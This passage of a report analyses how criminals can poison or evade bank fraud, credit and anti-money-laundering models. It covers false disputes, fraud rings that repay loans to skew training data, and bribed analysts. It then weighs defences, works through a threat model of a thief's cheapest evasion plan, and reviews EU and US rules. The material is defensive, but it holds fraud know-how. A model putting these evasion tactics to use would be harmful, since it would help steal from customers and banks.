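The defence nearly stopped the black-box attack on gradient-boosted trees but hardly protected the random forest with anomaly detection. According to the paper's introduction, average thefts by attackers with limited knowledge fell by between 31.89% and 95.55%. This range contradicts the detailed results, where the only increase was 31.89% and the decreases ranged from 12.84% to 100%.

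The defence increased false positives by between 13.37% and 82.72% in relative terms, depending on the model. The detectors' false positive rates were already high, at 4% to 9% of genuine payments. If a bank wrongly flags 5,000 of 100,000 genuine payments, the defence would raise that to between about 5,700 and 9,100.

The simulated frauds mainly helped the bank catch the thief's first attempt on each account, and later payments remained harder to detect. In one grey-box test, the weekly growth in theft from accounts protected by the support vector machine tripled, although total theft still fell by 68%. The defence also needs a clean starting dataset, which the team assumed experts had checked by hand. Because the attacks and the simulated frauds involved a thief using their own connection, the results may not apply to a Trojan that works inside the victim's usual session.

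In Di Pasquale (2025), *DEF-bench*, the best defence against a different poisoning attack was similarly weak when the thief had full knowledge. It cut thefts by only 13% in that case, compared with 96% in the black-box case and almost 100% in the grey-box case.

### Why outlier filters fail

An outlier filter removes training records that are far from the others. It can work against a crude attacker who adds strange records to distort the model, but a thief's payment must look ordinary to get through. If a customer usually sends between €100 and €800 and the thief sends €700, a filter strict enough to remove that payment would also remove many of the customer's own.

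In the experiment, neither filter helped consistently. Adversarial training with FGSM didn't help much either, changing the average theft from the neural network by between −6% and +13%.

Another common defence removes records that make the model less accurate. Paladini and colleagues expect this to work poorly, because the poisoned payments affect only a few customers and any loss of accuracy might take months to appear.

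Monitoring the incoming data has a related weakness. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, used the IEEE-CIS payment data to simulate periods of 30 to 180 days without fraud labels. The monitoring caught every change in the payments' features, but when the features stayed the same, it missed changes in which payments were fraudulent. A thief who copies ordinary behaviour well causes something close to this second kind of change.

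### Automatic retraining in practice

Paladini and colleagues assume that a bank retrains its model automatically, and soon enough that the training data includes frauds nobody has reported yet. The 13 banks in the ECB workshops didn't let their models keep learning after deployment. A bank that waits several months before training on new payments would have time to correct most of the labels, but its model would learn about new frauds later.

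Some online businesses update faster. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system at Amazon that combines several fraud scores and adjusts their weights whenever a new label arrives, without human intervention. It gives orders near the decision boundary more influence, according to

weight = β × e^(−αD)

where D is the order's distance from the boundary, and α and β are settings. Fraudsters tend to gather just below the boundary, so this helps the system learn from them once their orders have the right label. If an undetected fraud there gets a legitimate label, though, the same formula would presumably give the mistake extra weight. The paper doesn't test this.

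*SHERLOCK* (2025), a risk system for online shopping, retrains when the seven-day average of its main performance measure drops by 5%. It learns from cases that experts have reviewed, which should keep many missed frauds from entering the training data labelled as legitimate, since fraudsters would have to fool the experts too.

### False disputes

Customers can also put false labels into the data by disputing legitimate payments. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) notes that some chargebacks unrelated to payment fraud still lead to a fraud label. Butler and colleagues likewise say that some orders reported to Amazon as fraud aren't fraudulent.

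The studies here don't test deliberate false disputes, so we can only infer how such disputes would affect a model. Suppose 20 of 10,000 payments to one type of shop are fraudulent, and customers falsely dispute another 80. The recorded fraud rate rises from 0.2% to 1%, and the next model trained on those records may treat every customer of those shops as riskier. If the bank can stop only the 500 payments with the highest risk scores each day, each honest payment that moves into that group pushes out another payment, which may be fraudulent.

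Most people who file false disputes probably just want their money back, and the damage to the model is a side effect. A fraud ring that wanted to distort the model would need many cards and would risk exposing them, since banks can count how often a customer disputes payments. A few false disputes could distort the model more for a new type of shop with little payment history.

### Refused borrowers and repaid loans

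A lender's training data have no outcomes for refused applicants, and public data can't fill this gap. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* explains that the Lending Club dataset contains only accepted loans, whether repaid or not. Tan and colleagues describe the same problem with payments, where missed frauds eventually come to light but no one learns how a wrongly blocked payment would have turned out.

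This could help a first-party fraud ring, though no experiment here tests it. Suppose a lender has approved only 20 applicants with an unusual profile, and four of them defaulted. That 20% default rate is well above the 7.7% at which the lender in the first section breaks even. If a ring obtains 60 small loans under similar identities and repays them all, the rate falls to 4 in 80, or 5%. The next model trained on this data may then approve larger loans to people with that profile, including members of the ring who don't intend to repay.

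The labels in this attack are correct, because the borrowers repaid. The lender has few other outcomes to compare them with, since it refused most similar applicants. But the ring would need to get the first loans approved, pay interest on them and wait for the lender to retrain the model. Once the larger loans default, the lender can correct the model, so the ring has limited time to profit.

### Analysts' decisions as labels

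False labels can last longer in anti-money-laundering, because no customer complains. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026) says that models typically learn to predict suspicious activity reports instead of confirmed crime. Legitimate payments can also be labeled as suspicious, since investigators may flag a payment simply out of caution, according to *AMLgentex* (2025).

Careful launderers are the most likely to be missing from the training labels. In the simulated data of *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), only 14.5% of criminal payments receive a confirmed label, and those from evasive schemes receive one about half as often as those from standard schemes. If half of all criminal payments were evasive, the evasive ones would make up only about a third of the confirmed cases. A model trained on those cases would learn more about careless launderers than careful ones, and might raise even fewer alerts about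 the careful ones. The simulator's designer chose these rates, so they illustrate the problem without showing how large it is at a real bank.

A launderer might also try to influence the analysts whose decisions become training labels. If several mules with plausible explanations trigger similar alerts and analysts close them all, the next model may treat the pattern as harmless. This would be risky, because each alert could expose the mules. A more direct method would be to bribe an analyst to close alerts about the launderer's accounts, which is close to textbook label flipping.

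Some systems would spread such a false label further. *Enhancing Financial Fraud Detection with Human-in-the-Loop Feedback and Feedback Propagation* (2024) describes one that applies an analyst's decision on one transaction to others. On one dataset, analysts' feedback raised the area under the ROC curve by an average of 7.24%, and spreading that feedback added another 2.19%. These gains depend on the analysts usually being right, and the results don't show what would happen if one of them worked for the launderer.

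## Defences, their costs and the rules that apply

Cleaner training labels would help a bank's models, but they wouldn't stop anyone from reporting a false income or making a payment chosen to fool the models. Defences against these tactics differ in what they change for the attacker.

| Defence | What changes for the attacker | How it can fail | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the input at its source | A false statement needs a forgery, an accomplice or a real change | Bribed staff, stolen accounts, good forgeries | Applicants with nothing to check |
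| Rely less on inputs that are cheap to change | A cheap change moves the score less | The attacker changes the next-cheapest input | Customers whose scores those inputs improved |
| Limit what probing reveals | Each attempt costs more or teaches less | A surrogate model needs no probing | Customers who don't learn why a payment failed |
| Train on simulated attacks | Known tricks lower the score less | A trick nobody simulated | Customers who resemble the simulated frauds |
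| Put independent controls behind the model | A wrong score no longer completes the crime | Controls that share a weakness | Customers who have to wait |

### Checking an input at its source

The evidence for verification comes mostly from lending, where Garmaise's mortgage data and the study of European loan officers showed stronger signs of misreporting when a figure needed no proof. Neither study assigned checks at random, so the checked and unchecked cases may differ in other ways.

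A lender can avoid checking every applicant's income by scoring each application twice, once with the stated income and once with a cautious figure for the applicant's occupation, and asking for proof only if the decision changes. For the lender that breaks even at a default probability of 7.7%, an applicant whose probability is 4% with the stated income and 6% with the cautious figure can be approved without a check. If the probability rises from 6% to 9%, the decision depends on the income, which is then worth verifying. This saves work only if the lender does the same for other inputs the applicant could falsify, for example by omitting a debt.

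Verification fails when the attacker controls the source, as the bribed staff at TD Bank did, or takes over an account whose details the bank verified years ago.

### Relying less on cheap inputs

Removing every feature an attacker could edit lowered the accuracy of Kireev and colleagues' models by 7 to 12 percentage points, so a bank may prefer to keep these features but reduce their influence. To decide where to start, it can take known frauds, change one input at a time to the value that helps the thief most, and divide the fall in the fraud score by the estimated amount the thief would pay to make that change. Suppose a familiar-looking device lowers the score by 0.20 and costs €10, while an older account lowers it by 0.30 and costs €600. The device lowers the score 40 times as much per euro, so the bank should reduce the influence of the device input first.

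A model may make little use of inputs that are hard to change, as the neural network in *FRAUD-RLA* apparently did. The bank also has to revise its price estimates as forgery gets cheaper.

### Limiting what probing reveals

Hiding the exact score makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether a small change helped, but the attack in *FRAUD-RLA* fooled a neural network using only approvals and refusals. Limits on the number of attempts are more useful if the bank counts attempts across cards or applications that share a device, address or payee. A fraud ring can respond by sharing fewer of these details between its identities, but this raises its costs.

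Insiders are easier to limit because the bank controls the software they use. At the European bank, requiring a colleague to approve changes made after the first rating would have made retries slower and more visible. However, two officers with the same bonus might approve each other's changes.

Secrecy does not stop an attacker who practises on a surrogate model, as Carminati and colleagues' black-box attacker did. It also conflicts with the duty to explain refusals, and a genuine customer whose payment fails needs to know what to do next.

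### Training on attacks against raw payments

Many experiments with adversarial training change the model's features directly and so train it on payments that can't exist. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023), Melo, Bravo and colleagues instead changed the raw payments, calculated the resulting features and trained the model on those. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company.

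They used about 180 million card transactions from a payment network. The sample included every card with a fraudulent transaction but only 5% of the cards without one. They computed about 250 features designed for a production system, then kept only the 34 million payments made without the physical card, 1.2% of which were fraudulent. They trained on the first ten weeks of data, validated on the next four and tested on the last six.

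The team interviewed fraud experts and gave each change a cost, on a scale where making every change to the fullest extent costs 100. They describe the values as illustrative.

| What the thief changes | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network connection | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | Up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | Up to 26 |
| Card number, with the other card details unchanged | 33 |
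| The whole card, including its issuing network | 49 |

Some effects on the features are easy to calculate. If a card's total for the past hour is 1,200 and the thief cuts the current payment from 100 to 50, the total becomes 1,150. Switching to a new card resets the card's totals and counts. Changing the time of a payment is harder to handle, because it alters which other payments fall within the past hour or day, and recalculating the features exactly for every trial would take too long. For large groups, such as all payments to a big merchant, the team looked up the average value at the new time. For small groups, such as the payments on one card, they trained models to predict the new value. They dropped features that these models predicted badly, after checking that the detector performed about as well without them.

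The most effective attack tried possible changes to each input, kept the one that lowered the fraud score most, and repeated this within a cost limit. Even random search, with 500 tries, fooled the detector on 20% to 80% of frauds, depending on the limit. Both methods could try hundreds of versions of a payment for free, which a real thief can't do. The most effective attack had the further advantage of seeing the exact fraud score.

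The defence started with ordinary gradient-boosted trees. The team altered 5% of the frauds in the training data, kept their fraud labels, added more trees, and attacked the updated model again. They repeated this until performance under attack stopped improving. The method therefore works for the tree-based models that banks mostly use, unlike the gradient-based training that Kireev and colleagues tested.

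Melo and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve only where the detector flags at most 1% of genuine payments, scaled so that a perfect detector scores 1 and random ranking scores about 0.005. The undefended detector scored 0.42 and caught 58% of frauds when it flagged 1% of genuine payments. Moderate attacks cut its score by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones reduced it to the level of random ranking. Models trained on attacks avoided most of this damage but scored 4% to 7% lower on unaltered payments, or roughly 0.39 to 0.40. In validation, the loss was only about 1% for a model trained on the cheaper attacks.

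A model trained with an attack-cost limit of 30, which rules out new cards, resisted cheap attacks better than models trained with higher limits. A bank therefore has to decide how much it expects thieves to spend on an attack. Melo and colleagues didn't measure how much money thieves would have stolen with each attack.

They tested the trained models with new attacks designed against those models, which is more demanding than replaying old frauds, but the attacks used the same kinds of change as the training. Other studies found similar limits. Training loan models on several attacks at once protected them better than training on one, but training on redirected payments or simulated frauds still prepares a model only for tricks that somebody has thought of.

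### Controls behind the model

Suppose a model misses 60% of attack payments and a phone call to the customer stops 70% of those. If the two failures are unrelated, 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of the attack payments succeed. If the criminal has already persuaded the customer to pay, the call may stop only 10%, and 54% succeed. A second control helps most when it relies on information the attacker didn't need to fake to fool the model.

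Human review can't catch payments that never reach a reviewer, such as the six that got through in the production test by Cartella and colleagues. A bank could review some accepted payments, but a random sample would find little fraud. If one accepted payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, reviewing 5,000 at random would find 0.5 frauds on average. If the rate just below the cut-off is one in 200, reviewing 5,000 payments there would find 25. A separate detector for manipulation could select the payments to review, but the detectors that accurately identified appended payments had been trained on the attacks they were tested on.

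### A threat model for one payment system

Suppose a small bank scores transfers by adding 30 points for an unfamiliar device, 25 for a payee the customer hasn't paid before, and 1 for every €50 sent. It blocks transfers that score above 70. Last month ten thieves with stolen logins each tried to send €2,000 from their own device to a new payee. Each transfer scored 30 + 25 + 40 = 95, so the bank blocked all ten.

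To write a threat model, the bank lists its inputs and works out what this thief would pay to change each one:

- The thief can choose any amount up to the €2,000 in the account.
- Making the device look familiar costs €150.
- The payee becomes familiar after a wait, during which there is a 30% chance that the customer notices the intrusion and the thief gets nothing.

The feasible set contains every combination of an amount up to €2,000, a familiar or unfamiliar device, and a familiar or new payee. The bank should record the evidence for each cost estimate, since these estimates are probably the weakest part of the model.

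It then looks for the thief's most profitable plan. Without changing anything else, the thief can send €750, which scores exactly 70. If the thief uses a familiar-looking device, the full €2,000 scores only 65, so the thief makes €1,850 after costs. The model had a recall of 100% on last month's frauds, but it would stop neither of these payments.

The bank responds by cutting the points for an unfamiliar device to 10 and raising those for a new payee to 45. The previous attack now scores 85 and fails. If the bank tested only that attack, it would expect no losses. But a thief who knows the new points can wait until the payee is familiar and make €1,400 on average. If the bank then lengthens the wait, raising the chance of discovery to 60%, the thief does better by going back to the device and sending €1,250.

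| Thief's plan, with expected profit | Original points | New points | New points, longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a smaller amount | €750 | €750 | €750 |
| Imitate the device | €1,850 | €1,100 | €1,100 |
| Wait for the payee to become familiar | €1,400 | €1,400 | €800 |
| Imitate the device and wait | €1,250 | €1,250 | €650 |
| Bank's expected loss from the best plan | €2,000 | €1,400 | €1,250 |

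Another criminal may find different checks easy to pass. One who persuades the customer to make the transfer needs no extra effort to use a familiar device, because the customer already has one. The original points let that customer send €2,000 to a new payee, while the new points allow only €1,250.

The new points also affect honest customers. They block transfers of €1,250 to €2,250 from a familiar device to a new payee, and allow transfers of €2,000 to €3,000 from an unfamiliar device to a familiar payee. If honest customers make 400 of the newly blocked transfers a month and 100 of the newly allowed ones, the bank blocks 300 more honest transfers overall. With ten attacks a month, the new points reduce monthly losses by 10 × €600 = €6,000, so they are worthwhile only if each extra block costs less than €20.

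Halving or doubling the €150 doesn't change the thief's best plan in any column, so a rough estimate is enough. The chance of discovery matters more, because if it were 50% instead of 30%, a thief facing the new points would imitate the device.

A real model has too many inputs to calculate by hand, so the bank needs a program that alters raw payments, recomputes their features, discards impossible results and subtracts the thief's costs. The program should report money lost and honest payments blocked, along with recall. After every change to the defence, it should search for attacks again, using full details of the change.

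### Costs to honest customers

A small false-alarm rate can affect many people. At the 1% rate that Melo and colleagues used, their undefended detector would catch about 7 frauds and flag about 10 genuine payments in every 1,000 payments, so about 41% of its alerts would be real frauds. But their sample left out 95% of the cards without a fraud. With those cards included, there could be up to 20 times as many genuine payments, and the share of alerts that are real frauds could fall to about 3%.

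Training may also shift false alarms onto particular groups. Melo and colleagues' attacks included switching cards, which reset the payment history. An honest customer with a new card has a similarly empty history, so the trained models may have become more likely to flag such customers. The paper gives only the overall loss on unaltered payments, which could hide such a shift.

Stricter checks on loan applications are hardest on thin-file applicants, who have little credit history or few official records. They include young people, recent immigrants and workers paid in cash. Suppose 100 cash-paid workers apply to the lender that earns €500 on a repaid loan and loses €6,000 on a default, and 95 would repay. Lending to all 100 would earn 95 × €500 − 5 × €6,000 = €17,500. If the lender treats unverified income as zero and refuses everyone, it gives up that profit and 95 sound borrowers get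 no loan. It could accept other evidence or start with small loans, but a patient fraud ring could exploit either option.

Banks sometimes refuse or drop whole categories of customers they associate with a higher risk of money laundering, a practice called de-risking. The EBA warned in an opinion that unwarranted de-risking can harm customers and the fight against financial crime, and later issued its *Guidelines on MLTF risk management and access to financial services* (2023). A bank that closes accounts may report fewer alerts without detecting any more laundering.

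Delays affect customers who were never under suspicion. If the small bank in the example held every first transfer to a new payee for a day, and honest customers made 3,000 such transfers a month, it would delay 300 honest transfers for each of the ten attacks. A day's wait may be acceptable for a large investment but not for an urgent bill, so the bank could vary the delay with the amount and offer a faster check.

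### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its main duties on uses it classes as high-risk. The list in Annex III, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. A bank can therefore have different duties for its loan model and its card-fraud model, even though customers can manipulate both. Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services* notes that there is no equivalent exception for the assessment and pricing of life and health insurance.

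The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the list, which they call exhaustive. The list has no separate entry for a bank's own monitoring for money laundering. Credit models that assess only companies are outside the category. Adding a human decision-maker doesn't take a system out of it, so the European banks whose loan models only support staff can't avoid the duties on that ground alone. The draft also treats linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A fraud score that feeds into a loan decision might therefore count as part of the credit system. The Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, so the final text may differ.

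The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes changes caused by an adversary from other causes of unexpected results, such as a shift in the data. Article 15 makes broadly the same distinction, covering errors, faults and inconsistencies in one paragraph and attempts to exploit a system's vulnerabilities in another. Where appropriate, technical measures must address poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

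Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but it sets no minimum score and doesn't specify which attacks to test. It also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", a term that fits a hacker better than an applicant filling in a form or a loan officer editing it, since both are entitled to do so. The separate reference to inputs designed to cause mistakes could cover false statements by the applicant or the loan officer, but the wording is unclear.

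Its rule on feedback loops applies to systems that continue to learn after deployment. None of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops allowed their systems to do this. A model that a bank periodically retrains on the results of the model's own decisions can also develop a feedback loop, but the rule's wording may not cover it.

Lenders don't have to comply with these duties yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reports that the earlier date was 2 August 2026 and that the amendment entered into force on 27 July. Systems in use before the new date have to comply only if their design changes significantly after it, but those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. The amended article doesn't specify whether routine retraining on new loans counts as a significant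 change.

### US guidance and the NIST taxonomy

Three US bank regulators issued new guidance on managing model risk on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced general guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

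The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends that banks test models during development, have independent experts challenge them, compare predictions with outcomes, and monitor performance over time. These principles also apply to models bought from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. Regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

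The guidance doesn't mention attackers. A bank could follow its recommendations without testing its models on manipulated payments, and comparing model outputs with outcomes would miss laundering that nobody detected. The guidance's definition of a model excludes simple deterministic rules, such as an alert for cash deposits above a fixed sum. Its scope also excludes generative and agentic AI, including language models that summarise cases for analysts. The OCC says the regulators plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

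NIST's 2025 taxonomy does cover attackers, but it is voluntary. It classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and it discusses possible defences. A bank could use it to classify the theft in the invented example as an evasion attack on a finished model, but would still have to estimate what it costs to imitate a device and decide how large a loss it can accept.
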